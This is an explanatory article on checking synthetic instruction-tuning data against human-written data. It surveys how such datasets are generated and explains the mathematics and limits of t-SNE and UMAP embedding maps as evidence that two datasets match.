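# Checking synthetic instruction-tuning data against human data: embedding comparisons, case studies and their limits

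## What is synthetic instruction data, and what does checking it against human data involve?

Synthetic instruction data is text written wholly or partly by a language model and used to train models to answer requests. Chatbot developers use it because human writers are slow and expensive, while a model can produce millions of examples in days. Judging the quality of those examples is harder, and a common approach is to compare them with examples that people wrote.

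A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This makes it good at continuing text, but not necessarily at answering requests. *Self-Instruct* (2023), a paper by researchers at the University of Washington, reported that the original GPT-3 mostly responded to instructions with irrelevant and repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. Instruction tuning fixes this by training the model further on instruction-response pairs, each containing a request and the answer the model should learn to give. In one pair from *Self-Instruct*, both parts of which GPT-3 wrote, the instruction is "Given a word, find out its length and its number of vowels", followed by the word "hello", and the response is "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2".

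Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, write such a dataset as a list of pairs $(I_1, R_1), \dots, (I_n, R_n)$. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make each response more probable given its instruction, which amounts to minimising

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(R_k \mid I_k).$$

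No term in that sum depends on whether $R_k$ is correct. If the response above had said that "hello" has three vowels, training would have pushed the model towards three just as strongly. When a model writes the responses, Ma and colleagues call it the teacher model, and they call the model trained on those responses the student model. The student learns the teacher's mistakes along with everything else in the responses.

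### How models write the pairs

*Self-Instruct* set the pattern for growing a large dataset from a small one. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks by hand. They then showed GPT-3 numbered lists of eight tasks and left the ninth blank for it to fill. Six of the eight came from the human seeds and two from GPT-3's earlier output, to keep the results varied. For each new instruction, GPT-3 also produced an output and, where the task needed one, an input. For classification tasks it wrote the label before the input, because otherwise it favoured one label, for example by writing mostly grammatical sentences for a task about spotting grammar errors. A new instruction joined the pool only if its ROUGE-L score, which measures shared word sequences, stayed below 0.7 against every instruction already there. This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples for about $600,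 but one of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found faults in nearly half of it. Stanford's Alpaca dataset used the same approach, with 175 seeds and a newer OpenAI model.

Another method rewrites existing instructions to make them harder. *WizardLM* (2023) gave ChatGPT an instruction with one of six orders. Five were to make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, going deeper, being more concrete, requiring more reasoning steps, or complicating the input. The sixth was to write a new, rarer instruction in the same domain. The prompt for adding a constraint allowed only 10 to 20 extra words, so that difficulty would rise gradually. Four rounds turned Alpaca's 52,000 instructions into 250,000. The researchers discarded a rewritten instruction if ChatGPT's reply was short and contained the word "sorry", so the finished set depends on what ChatGPT could already answer.

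Another method starts from existing text and works back to a request. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used 3,200 human-written pairs to train a model to predict the instruction from the response. They then used it to generate an instruction for each of 502,133 web passages. *LongForm* (2023) calls much the same idea "reverse instructions", and it is still in use. *HSS-Synth* (2026) includes a prompt for it that tells the model to name the text's domain and genre, list its key points, state its length and never hint that a source text exists. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Real to Synthetic*, use the document more loosely. Given a web page, their model describes a person who might be reading it and why, then writes that person's question. For an abstract on thyroid samples, it generated a medical researcher developing a diagnostic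 tool, who wants to know how to test for several mutations at once.

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generates instructions without a seed. A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed format, in which a marker opens the user's turn. The researchers gave Llama 3 only that marker. Because a user's message had always followed the marker in training, the model continued the text by writing one. The researchers fed the message back to get a response, and repeated this until they had 4 million pairs. They guess that the model retains an implicit memory of the instructions it trained on. If so, Magpie's requests resemble Meta's private training data, which may or may not resemble what people ask.

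### Who wrote which half

"Synthetic" therefore covers several arrangements, and which parts of the data can be compared with human data depends on the arrangement. Ma and colleagues list who wrote the instructions and responses in a dozen existing datasets, which cover three of the four possible combinations of human and model authorship. Backtranslation supplies the fourth, in which a model writes instructions for human-written responses.

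| Instruction | Response | Example | Pairs | What a comparison can test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | Human | Dolly | 15,011 | Nothing synthetic; usable as a human reference set |
| Human | Model | Ma and colleagues' Llama 3.1 set | 453,055 | The responses |
| Model | Human | Li and colleagues' set, after filtering | 41,821 | The instructions, and whether they fit the responses |
| Model | Model | Alpaca | 52,002 | Both halves, and whether they fit each other |

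Even instruction data written entirely by humans can be written to assignment. Thousands of employees of the software company Databricks wrote the Dolly dataset to set categories such as brainstorming and summarisation, according to the TensorFlow dataset catalogue.

Ma and colleagues took the opening messages that real users had typed to chatbots in a collection called LMSYS-Chat-1M, removed toxic conversations and duplicates, and had Llama 3.1 answer the rest. Comparing those instructions with the human ones would be close to pointless, since they are the same messages. It is still an open question whether the responses match what a capable person would have written. Checking this requires human-written responses from another source, because the responses in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from 25 different models.

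In backtranslated data, the instructions are synthetic and the responses are text that people wrote for other purposes. Matching human data here means that someone might plausibly make the request and that the passage would satisfy them. A request built to the *HSS-Synth* prompt, with its list of required points and its target length in tokens (the word fragments that models process), does not look much like anything a person would type. Even human-written responses can differ from those in a given human reference set. Responses in Li and colleagues' human seed pairs averaged 1,072 characters, against 1,663 for the web passages that survived their strictest filter. Instructions averaged 148 characters in the seeds, 352 in the unfiltered synthetic data and 115 after filtering, so filtering brought their average length closer to that of the seeds.

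When a model writes both the instruction and the response, either can differ from what people write. Each can also look human on its own while the response answers a different request.

Some recent datasets don't fit neatly into the table. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) turned about 18 million real user queries into templates with blanks. A model fills the blanks from a human-written document and writes an answer, at least 80% of which is copied from that document. This produced more than a billion pairs, and it is hard to say whether a person or a model wrote any of them. *It's All Training* (2026) goes to the other extreme with SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion tokens of model-written queries, reasoning and answers based on 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Models train on it from scratch, with no separate instruction-tuning stage. People can read only a tiny fraction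 of datasets this large, so some of the checking has to be automatic.

### Turning texts into numbers

Comparing texts automatically requires a measure of similarity that a computer can calculate. Counting shared words, as ROUGE-L does, misses paraphrases. The usual alternative is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, produced by a model called an encoder. Xu and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both used an encoder named all-mpnet-base-v2, which turns any text into 768 numbers. According to its model card, Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, the developers trained it on more than a billion pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question with its answer or a paper's title with its abstract. They trained it to pick out a text's true partner from among other, randomly drawn texts. The encoder therefore rates two texts as similar roughly when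 they are the sort of texts that occur as partners in those collections, which usually, but not always, means that they have similar meanings.

The standard measure of closeness between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}.$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Suppose an encoder produced only two numbers per text and represented three texts as $(4,3)$, $(3,4)$ and $(-3,4)$. Each vector has length 5. The first two texts have similarity $(12+12)/25 = 0.96$, and the first and third have similarity $(-12+12)/25 = 0$. Doubling the first vector to $(8,6)$ changes neither result, because the measure depends only on direction. It ranges from 1 for vectors in the same direction to −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

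Sentence Transformers' *Semantic Textual Similarity* gives an example using real sentences and a smaller encoder. "The weather is lovely today" and "It's so sunny outside!" share no words but have a similarity score of 0.67. Their scores against "He drove to the stadium" are 0.10 and 0.14, respectively.

Researchers have to choose how similar two texts must be to count as close, and a score such as 0.85 doesn't mean the same thing from one encoder to another. Zhu and colleagues treated instructions with a similarity above 0.85 as duplicates when they cleaned their human data. Patel and colleagues set a cut-off of 0.865 by hand for matching documents to templates, using a different encoder that they had tuned for the purpose. A score above that cut-off meant only that a document might suit a template.

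### Four properties that come apart

A claim that synthetic data is "as good as" human data can refer to at least four properties. Fidelity is how easily each synthetic example could pass for a member of the human reference set. Coverage is how much of the human reference set has synthetic examples near it. Diversity is how much the examples within one dataset differ from each other. Quality is whether an example is valid, correct and useful, judged on its own. Only fidelity and coverage require a human reference set.

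Papers use these terms differently. The distinction between fidelity and diversity comes from work on generative models, much of it on images. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposed coverage as a measure of diversity. *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (Havrilla, Dai and colleagues, 2024) likewise groups "self-similarity" and "coverage" under diversity, and defines quality relative to a target task. When comparing synthetic data with human data, it is useful to measure self-similarity and coverage separately, because a dataset can be extremely varied and still contain nothing that people ask for.

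In a toy example, the human reference set has ten requests: five for recipes, three for spreadsheet formulas and two for cover letters. Two requests count as near each other if they share a topic, and a synthetic request passes as human if it is on one of the three human topics. Here are four synthetic datasets of ten pairs each.

| Synthetic dataset | Fidelity | Coverage | Diversity | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
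| A: ten recipe requests, all answered correctly | 10/10 | 5/10 | 1 topic | 10/10 |
| B: the human mix of topics, six answers wrong | 10/10 | 10/10 | 3 topics | 4/10 |
| C: ten topics absent from the human set, all answered correctly | 0/10 | 0/10 | 10 topics | 10/10 |
| D: one request on each human topic and seven on other topics, all answered correctly | 3/10 | 10/10 | 10 topics | 10/10 |

Dataset D reaches full coverage with three requests because its single recipe request counts as near all five human recipe requests. This form of coverage does not measure proportions. Dataset B is worrying because comparing only the requests would show a perfect match with the human set, yet a student model trained on B would learn six wrong answers.

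Failures of the B kind do occur. One of the faulty pairs printed in *Self-Instruct* makes a sensible request, which is to work out which of several interview candidates has the highest salary. But the pair is useless, because the input lists a few numbers for each candidate without saying that any of them is a salary, and the response is "Highest salary".

### What a check decides

There are three ways to check synthetic data against human data. One is to plot the embeddings of both datasets on a two-dimensional map and see where they overlap. Another is to compute a score, such as the share of human examples that have a synthetic example nearby in embedding space. The third is to read human and synthetic examples side by side and compare them directly.

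Each check is meant to help decide whether to train on the data as it stands, filter it, or collect more. Low fidelity or low quality is a reason to filter, while low coverage is a reason to collect more, because deleting examples can't fill a gap.

Filtering is the usual choice. Li and colleagues had their own model grade every backtranslated pair on a five-point scale, and the strictest cutoff kept 41,821 of the 502,133 pairs. Training on the unfiltered pairs did not improve the student model, however many they added, but training on the best-graded ones did. Their filter graded the pairs for quality without comparing them with the human seed pairs, so its success is little evidence of whether a comparison would have selected the same examples.

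SYNTH is an example of collecting more data. Its builders began with about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors class as vital, then added 8,698 on law, medicine and chemistry after evaluations exposed gaps. They also designed a fifth of the queries to call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Queries generated from source passages would otherwise all come with confident answers, and a model trained on them would learn to answer everything.

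## How are embedding maps of the two kinds of data made and read?

An embedding map is a scatter plot in which each dot represents one text and its colour shows which dataset the text came from. If the map is accurate, dots lie close together when an encoder gave their texts similar embeddings. Papers that introduce a synthetic dataset often include a map as evidence that the data is realistic, varied or both.

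### Making the map

The first step is to draw a sample from each dataset. Sample sizes matter because 600 texts will include more unusual ones than 60 texts from the same source, and so spread further across the plot. *AIDE* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that generates about 3,000 training examples for a task from ten seed examples. Li, Zhu and colleagues plotted 600 of these synthetic examples against 60 real test questions about code, and another 600 against 153 real questions about cause and effect. In the code plot, which had ten synthetic points for every real one, the synthetic points would probably have looked more spread out even if both sets had come from the same source.

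Researchers then choose which part of each pair to embed. For Magpie's map, Xu and colleagues embedded only the instructions, as Liang, Bai and colleagues (2024) did for a Chinese dataset in *COIG-CQIA*. Maps like these contain no information about the responses. Xu and colleagues checked Magpie's responses separately with a reward model, a model that scores answers. They compared its score for each response with its score for the answer that Llama 3, before any instruction tuning, gave to the same instruction. Embedding the instruction and response together would include the response in the map, but the response is usually much longer and would tend to dominate the embedding.

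Next, an encoder embeds the chosen texts. Magpie used all-mpnet-base-v2 for its map, and AIDE used two encoders from the company Jina, one for code and one for English text. An algorithm, usually t-SNE or UMAP, then reduces each embedding to two numbers, which become the dot's coordinates. Finally, the dots are coloured by source. The algorithm never receives the source labels, so it cannot use them to separate the datasets.

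### How t-SNE places the dots

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, tries to give each text the same neighbours on the page as it has in the encoder's space. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the algorithm compactly. There are $n$ texts with embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and the task is to find positions $y_1, \dots, y_n$ in the plane. t-SNE begins by calculating how strongly each text $i$ is tied to each other text $j$:

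$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_j - x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_k - x_i\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}.$$

The numerator is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on $x_i$ with width $\sigma_i$. The denominator makes the affinities from $i$ add up to 1, so $P_{j|i}$ is like the probability of picking text $j$ in a random draw that favours texts near $i$.

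The user doesn't set the widths directly. Instead, the user picks a single number called the perplexity, $\rho$, and the algorithm adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until

$$-\sum_{j \neq i} P_{j|i} \log_2 P_{j|i} = \log_2 \rho.$$

The left-hand side is the entropy of the affinities from $i$, which is higher when they are spread over more texts. If 30 texts had an affinity of 1/30 each and all the others had none, the entropy would be $\log_2 30$ and the perplexity would be 30. Perplexity is therefore roughly the number of neighbours with a substantial affinity to each dot, although real affinities decrease gradually, without a sharp cutoff.

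For example, suppose a dataset contains only two texts besides the one being compared, at distances 1 and 2 from it. With $\sigma_i = 1$, its affinities to them are 0.82 and 0.18, giving a perplexity of 1.6. Doubling the width to $\sigma_i = 2$ makes the affinities more even, at 0.59 and 0.41, and raises the perplexity to nearly 2.

Because every text must have the same perplexity, $\sigma_i$ is small in crowded regions and large in sparse ones, so even an unusual text gets its full quota of neighbours, however far away they are. A small human sample may not be able to fill that quota by itself. If a plot contains 60 human examples and the perplexity is 100, each human example will also have some affinity to synthetic ones, which pulls the two groups together.

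The affinity from $i$ to $j$ can differ from the affinity from $j$ to $i$, because the two texts have different widths. t-SNE averages the two and divides by $n$, so that the affinities over all ordered pairs add up to 1:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{P_{i|j} + P_{j|i}}{2n}.$$

For dots on the page, the affinity has a different shape:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}\left(1 + \lVert y_k - y_l\rVert^2\right)^{-1}}.$$

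The numerator comes from the t-distribution that gives t-SNE its name. It has heavier tails than the bell curve, so it falls off more slowly with distance. At distance 1, a bell curve of width 1 has a height of 0.61 and the t-curve has a height of 0.5. At distance 4, the heights are 0.0003 and 0.059. A pair with a low affinity in the encoder's space therefore has to be far apart on the page. t-SNE needs this because a plane has much less room to keep points apart. At most three points in a plane can all be equally far from one another, compared with 769 in a space of 768 dimensions. If t-SNE also used a bell curve on the page, many moderately dissimilar texts would crowd together in the middle.

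Finally, t-SNE looks for the positions that minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij} \log \frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}.$$

The divergence is zero when the affinities on the page exactly match those in the encoder's space, and some mismatches increase it more than others. A pair with an affinity of 0.1 in the encoder's space and 0.01 on the page adds $0.1 \times \ln 10 = 0.23$ to the total. If the values are swapped, the pair adds $-0.02$, and the mismatch increases the divergence only because the excess affinity on the page has to come from other pairs. So t-SNE penalises separating neighbours much more than placing dissimilar texts close together.

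The algorithm moves the dots in small steps that reduce the divergence. At first it inflates the affinities from the encoder's space so that groups form quickly, which is called early exaggeration. The dots can usually settle into many arrangements that no small step can improve, so different starting positions can lead to different maps. The axes have no units or meaning. Each dot's position depends on all the other texts in the plot, so adding a third dataset can rearrange the first two.

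UMAP, the main alternative, is also designed to preserve neighbourhoods. It builds a network that links each text to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, then arranges the dots by pulling linked ones together and pushing randomly chosen others apart. It doesn't divide by a total over all pairs, which makes it faster on large datasets. Users set the number of neighbours and a minimum spacing between dots instead of a perplexity.

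### Wide clouds

The most common claim is that one dataset's points enclose the others'. Xu and colleagues mapped Magpie-Pro, the million pairs they generated with the larger Llama 3 model, alongside Alpaca, UltraChat and a dataset made with WizardLM's rewriting method. Magpie-Pro's t-SNE plot enclosed the area the other three covered, which they took to suggest that Magpie-Pro had a broader or more diverse range of topics.

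The map is evidence that Magpie's instructions range more widely than those in three earlier synthetic datasets. It can't show whether they cover what people ask, because it includes no human data. Xu and colleagues had suitable human data, since they trained models on ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real conversations with ChatGPT, to compare with Magpie. They also took their mapping procedure from the paper that introduced WildChat. In a separate check, they had the smaller Llama 3 model sort Magpie-Pro's instructions into categories. More than half were requests for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics, which they say is in line with what real users ask for. This is more direct evidence about human requests, but a dataset could match people's broad categories and still miss most of the topics within them.

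Liang and colleagues make the same claim in favour of human data. COIG-CQIA contains 45,173 pairs drawn from 18 Chinese sources, including question-and-answer forums, encyclopaedias and exams, and humans reviewed all of them. They report that on a UMAP plot of the instructions, COIG-CQIA encloses the combined range of five other Chinese datasets. One of those five is entirely synthetic, two are partly synthetic, and two repackage existing datasets. COIG-CQIA isn't purely human either, since templates supplied the wording of many of its instructions and GPT-4 wrote the responses for at least one of its sources.

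Their training results give little reason to value width for its own sake. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model averaged 73.1 across a set of tests after training on all of COIG-CQIA, and 73.8 after training on the same number of pairs from Firefly, one of the enclosed datasets. Training on a more balanced selection of 12,687 pairs from COIG-CQIA raised the average to 74.8. The selection can't cover any region that the full dataset doesn't, so the improvement must have come from something other than width. On open-ended tasks, the same model scored 83.5 after training on only 240 pairs from Ruozhiba, a forum for jokes and logical traps, compared with 68.7 after training on the full dataset. This comparison may overstate Ruozhiba's advantage, because GPT-4 wrote its responses and GPT-4o graded the tests.

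A dataset's spread on a map can also disagree with other measures of diversity. In the AIDE map for cause and effect, the synthetic examples extend beyond the real ones on all sides. But the same paper reports a higher Self-BLEU score for the synthetic data, 0.21 against 0.15. Self-BLEU measures how much the texts in one dataset share the same word sequences, so a higher score means less diversity. Both results could be right, since a dataset can cover many topics while reusing the same phrases.

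### Overlap, separation and clumps

The AIDE map for code looks quite different from the one for cause and effect. The synthetic and real examples for code are "largely disjoint" according to the paper's text, but according to the figure's caption, the synthetic data covers the real examples in both tasks. Li and colleagues conclude from the two maps that the method covers "different distributions of the target task space", and that this explains why training on the data helps. But if a map supports the method when the synthetic data encloses the real examples, a map where the data misses them should count against the method, or at least need explaining. The mismatch may be due to the ten seeds for each of these tasks, which came from other public datasets because the benchmark has no training examples of its own.

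Training on the synthetic data raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, from 46.7% to 91.7% on the code task and from 47.7% to 99.2% on cause and effect. The improvement was almost as large on the task with the disjoint map as on the one with the enclosing map. The maps would have been a poor guide here to whether the data was worth using, though two tasks are too few to generalize from.

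In *FLARE*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) interpret one set of maps in several ways. They generated questions, answers and pictures to train a model that handles both text and images, then plotted them against existing datasets, which they call "real" although people did not necessarily write them. Where synthetic text mixed with existing text, they took it as a sign that the synthetic data had captured the style and content of the original. Their questions about the differences between two similar images formed a separate pattern, which they took as a sign that these questions could add something new to the data. When their synthetic images failed to match those in ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, they said there was room for improvement.

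The last two readings can be reconciled because they describe different kinds of separation. The questions about paired images were synthetic examples with few existing ones nearby, which is low fidelity and may be deliberate. The ScienceQA gap consists of existing examples with few synthetic ones nearby, which is low coverage. It is also a rare case of researchers treating a map as evidence of a weakness in their own data.

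Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, used a map to compare two ways of generating data. Dynamic programming is a method for planning a sequence of decisions, such as how much stock to order each month. The researchers started with 91 textbook problems. In forward generation, GPT-4o adapted a problem to a new setting and then solved it. In backward generation, the researchers changed the numbers in a problem's solution code and had GPT-4o write a new problem to fit. On a t-SNE plot of the problem descriptions, the synthetic problems surrounded both the original problems and the 132 test problems. The backward problems formed dense clusters, which the researchers took as a sign of fidelity, while the forward problems spread out, which the researchers took as a sign of diversity.

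Evidence from outside the map supports part of this reading. The backward problems all share the mathematical structures of the 91 originals, so they should cluster. Backward generation is reliable because running the code gives a known answer to check against, but a plot of problem descriptions doesn't show this. Some of the forward problems were incoherent or had wrong solutions, and an incoherent problem may well land in an empty part of the map and count towards diversity. A training experiment gives better evidence for the trade-off. Backward problems helped more when the training set was small, forward problems became more valuable as it grew, and an even mix did best at the larger sizes.

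Overlap on a map can mislead because two problems with almost the same wording could easily be neighbours even if they need completely different algorithms. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two inventory problems, one covering a fixed number of months and the other going on forever. They therefore filtered worked examples for GPT-4o by mathematical structure before comparing their meaning.

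Training data can also overlap with a test set on the map because of leakage, meaning that it contains the test questions or close copies of them. Leakage makes the test scores too high, and the map alone can't distinguish leaked test data from relevant training data. Zhou and colleagues checked for leakage by searching for long word sequences shared between their 91 original problems and the test set, and flagged 6 of the 132 test problems.

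Maps of data other than language are read in the same way. *LLM Driven Design of Continuous Optimization Problems with Controllable High-level Properties* (2026) plots model-generated optimisation problems beside a standard benchmark, using measured features of each problem in place of text embeddings. The generated problems partly overlapped the benchmark and partly filled the space around it, which the paper interprets as an expansion of the benchmark. The paper also reports a trustworthiness score close to the maximum of 1. This score measures how far neighbours on the map were already neighbours before the reduction. It helps in judging whether the map is faithful to the features, but not whether a new region is worth filling.

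### What would have counted against the data?

Almost any arrangement of dots has a favourable reading, and usually a less favourable one too.

| On the map | Favourable reading | Other possible causes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic dots mix with the comparison data | Fidelity (Liu and colleagues) | Near-copies of the seeds, or leaked test questions |
| Synthetic dots lie apart | Novelty (Liu and colleagues) | Requests that are off topic, malformed or formatted differently |
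| The synthetic cloud encloses the rest | Diversity (Xu and colleagues) | A larger sample, or incoherent requests at the edges |
| Synthetic dots form dense clusters | Fidelity (Zhou and colleagues) | Repetition |

A reader who accepted all of the published interpretations would approve all four toy datasets from the previous section. Dataset A, which contains only recipe requests, would appear as a dense cluster inside the human cloud and could pass for faithful. Dataset B, in which six out of ten answers are wrong, would overlap the human requests perfectly. Dataset C, which shares no topics with the human set, would sit apart and look novel. Dataset D would surround the human requests and look diverse.

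How to read a map depends on what the data is for, so developers need to decide that before drawing it. If a developer wants a chatbot to handle the requests in a human reference set, then human dots with no synthetic dots nearby count against the data, and so does a synthetic cluster that occupies only one corner of the human cloud. Synthetic dots outside the human cloud can't be judged until someone reads the examples they represent. If the aim is to add a missing skill, the developer can name the region that the synthetic data should fill, and the data fails if it doesn't. It also helps to plot a second sample from the same human source in its own colour. The two human samples won't overlap perfectly, and the gaps between them give a standard for judging the gaps between human and synthetic data.

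### What maps are good for

Someone with an encoder and a few thousand texts can make an embedding map on an ordinary computer in minutes, with no human graders or training runs. This makes maps a reasonable way to take a first look at a dataset too large to read.

Embedding maps are best at showing large differences. Bergam and colleagues cite earlier proofs that t-SNE keeps clusters apart on the map when they are sufficiently well separated in the data. If a synthetic dataset had no medical questions and the human one had thousands, and the encoder put medicine well away from everything else, the map would very likely show a separate cluster containing only human data. But clear clusters on the map don't reliably indicate clusters in the data, since Bergam and colleagues prove that they can come from data with hardly any cluster structure.

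Maps can also expose duplicates. If a model has written nearly the same request 500 times, the copies will usually form a tight cluster. The original embeddings are better for removing duplicates, though. Xu and colleagues found repeats in Magpie by measuring the distance from each instruction to its nearest neighbour in the encoder's full space.

Perhaps the most practical use of a map is choosing which examples to read. Anyone can read twenty pairs from a cluster where only one colour appears. In the AIDE map for code, reading twenty examples from each side of the gap might show that the synthetic questions cover different programming topics, which could matter a great deal, or only that they lay out the code differently.

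## Can a t-SNE or UMAP map show that two datasets match?

A map alone can't show that two datasets match. If human and synthetic texts form separate clusters, their embeddings almost certainly differ in some way, but the width of the gap is a poor measure of how much. If the dots mix, a very large difference is unlikely, but many smaller ones could remain.

### Why a small difference can look like a wide gap

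Bergam and colleagues proved that the same t-SNE map can come from a dataset whose clusters are far apart and from one whose clusters barely differ. They measured separation with the silhouette score. For a text $i$, let $a$ be its average distance to the other texts in its own cluster, and let $b$ be its average distance to the texts in the nearest other cluster. The text's score is

$$S(i) = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)},$$

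and the dataset's score is the average over all its texts. A score near 1 means tight clusters that are far apart, and a score near 0 means hardly any separation.

Suppose human requests form one cluster and synthetic requests form another, with every squared distance equal to 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters. Then $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, so the silhouette score is $(3-1)/3 \approx 0.67$. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the distances to $\sqrt{101} \approx 10.05$ within clusters and $\sqrt{109} \approx 10.44$ between them, and the score falls to about 0.04. A human request was three times as far from the synthetic requests as from other human requests, and now it is only 4% farther. If t-SNE starts from the same positions, it produces exactly the same map for both datasets.

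The reason is in the formula for the affinities. With a constant $C$ added to every squared distance $d_{ij}^2$, the affinity from text $i$ to text $j$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\, e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2} \sum_{k \neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}.$$

The factor $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The affinities are therefore unchanged at every width, so the perplexity setting gives the same widths and the rest of t-SNE is the same too. In the example, with a width of 1, a text's affinity to a member of the other cluster is $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$ times its affinity to a member of its own. That ratio depends only on the difference between the squared distances, which is 8 in both datasets.

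Bergam and colleagues showed that for any dataset and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original's and which has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity. They built one for gene-activity data from 2,638 cells, and its map was almost impossible to tell apart from the original's. But an exact impostor needs many dimensions. The original data had 50 and the impostor had 2,637, one fewer than the number of cells. By the same arithmetic, an encoder that produces 768 numbers per text couldn't produce an exact impostor with more than 769 texts.

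Approximate impostors are easier to find, because random noise has much the same effect as adding a constant. If every embedding contains some variation of its own, spread over hundreds of dimensions, that variation adds a similar amount to every squared distance. Text embeddings seem to behave this way. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, mapped 485,900 paragraphs from Simple English Wikipedia and found that the distances between paragraphs tended to be similar. Multidimensional scaling, which is designed to reproduce the distances themselves, produced a fuzzy blob, while t-SNE and UMAP produced clusters on recognisable topics such as video games and mathematics. Ignoring the constant helps t-SNE show clusters despite the noise, but it also removes the information about how large a gap is.

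The impostor does keep the order of the distances, so each text has the same nearest neighbours as before, and in the example above those neighbours still come from the text's own source. t-SNE also never receives the source labels, so in a plot with hundreds of dots, islands that line up with the colours are unlikely to be an accident and are good evidence that the two sources differ somehow. The synthetic data might be about other subjects, or the model might end every request with a question mark.

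### How easily a map changes

Nearly identical datasets can also give completely different maps, because adding a constant to every squared distance doesn't change a t-SNE map. Verma's *Perils of Using t-SNE (and friends)* gives an example with three points whose squared distances are 5, 10 and 10. Adding 10,000 to each and then dividing by 10,000 gives 1.0005, 1.0010 and 1.0010. The division doesn't change the map either, because t-SNE's kernel widths shrink in proportion. t-SNE therefore draws the same map from three points that are almost equidistant. This works for any dataset, so every map t-SNE can draw could have come from nearly equidistant data, and any two nearly equidistant datasets of the same size are almost the same.

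Bergam and colleagues showed this with 200 equidistant points. Carefully chosen changes of no more than 1% to the squared distances produced strikingly different pictures.

They also drew 400 points from two bell-shaped clusters in 2,000 dimensions. t-SNE showed the two clusters clearly, but adding one point at the average position of all the others made the clusters disappear from the map. In so many dimensions, nearly every point is closer to the centre than to any other point. For example, in a large set of points whose squared distances from each other are all 1, each point's squared distance to the centre is just under 0.5. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point, which reduced the affinity between members of the same cluster. The effect is strongest at low perplexity, where each point shares its affinity among few neighbours.

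Maps of real text were harder to disrupt. Bergam and colleagues mapped embeddings of 2,225 BBC News articles on five topics, then halved the map's silhouette score by adding 220 points. Because these points were averages of embeddings, it isn't clear that actual requests would have the same effect. Short, vague requests like "Can you help me with this?" seem the most likely to have central embeddings. UMAP maps changed less than t-SNE maps when a single point was added, although several points could still change the shape of their clusters considerably.

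All of these changes were designed to cause trouble, and t-SNE is much more stable under ordinary ones. In *A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions*, Atzberger, Cech and colleagues (2024) made 38,941 scatterplots from three text collections: newsgroup posts, song lyrics, and texts on school subjects. They used four mapping algorithms and six ways of representing texts, one of them including the all-mpnet-base-v2 encoder. They compared pairs of plots that differed in only one respect: one step in a setting, the random seed that fixes the starting positions, or noise in the word counts.

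t-SNE has a reputation for being unstable, but when the seed changed, it kept each text's neighbours more consistent than the other three algorithms did. When a setting changed, it did better than UMAP and self-organising maps, a method that arranges texts on a grid. The researchers left multidimensional scaling out of that comparison, because the one setting they varied, a limit on the number of steps, made no difference to its maps. Of t-SNE's settings, perplexity mattered most. UMAP's neighbourhoods were quite sensitive to its settings, but its overall layout was the most stable across seeds.

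These tests made fairly small changes. A step in perplexity was from 25 to 35, for example, not from 5 to 55. Even the highest level of noise couldn't change the count of a word that appeared only once or twice in a document, because the researchers rounded the results to whole numbers. Stability also doesn't show that a map is accurate, since the map of an impostor dataset is exactly as stable as the map of the original.

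### What overlap rules out

Proofs that t-SNE keeps well-separated clusters apart partly answer how different human and synthetic texts could still be when they mix on a map. Verma explains that the first proof, from 2017, needed an unrealistically large number of clusters. Later ones were more practical, and Arora, Hu and Kothari proved that t-SNE with early exaggeration pulls the members of each cluster together while keeping the clusters separate. If two datasets met the conditions of that proof, their map would show two separate groups. A map where they mix is therefore evidence that they don't meet those conditions, at least in the encoder's space.

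The proof's conditions are strict, though. Bergam and colleagues cite work by Yang, Chen and Corander, who found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. Those datasets didn't meet the conditions, so they don't contradict the proof. But they show that two quite distinct datasets can still overlap in a t-SNE map. Verma says there are no theoretical results for UMAP.

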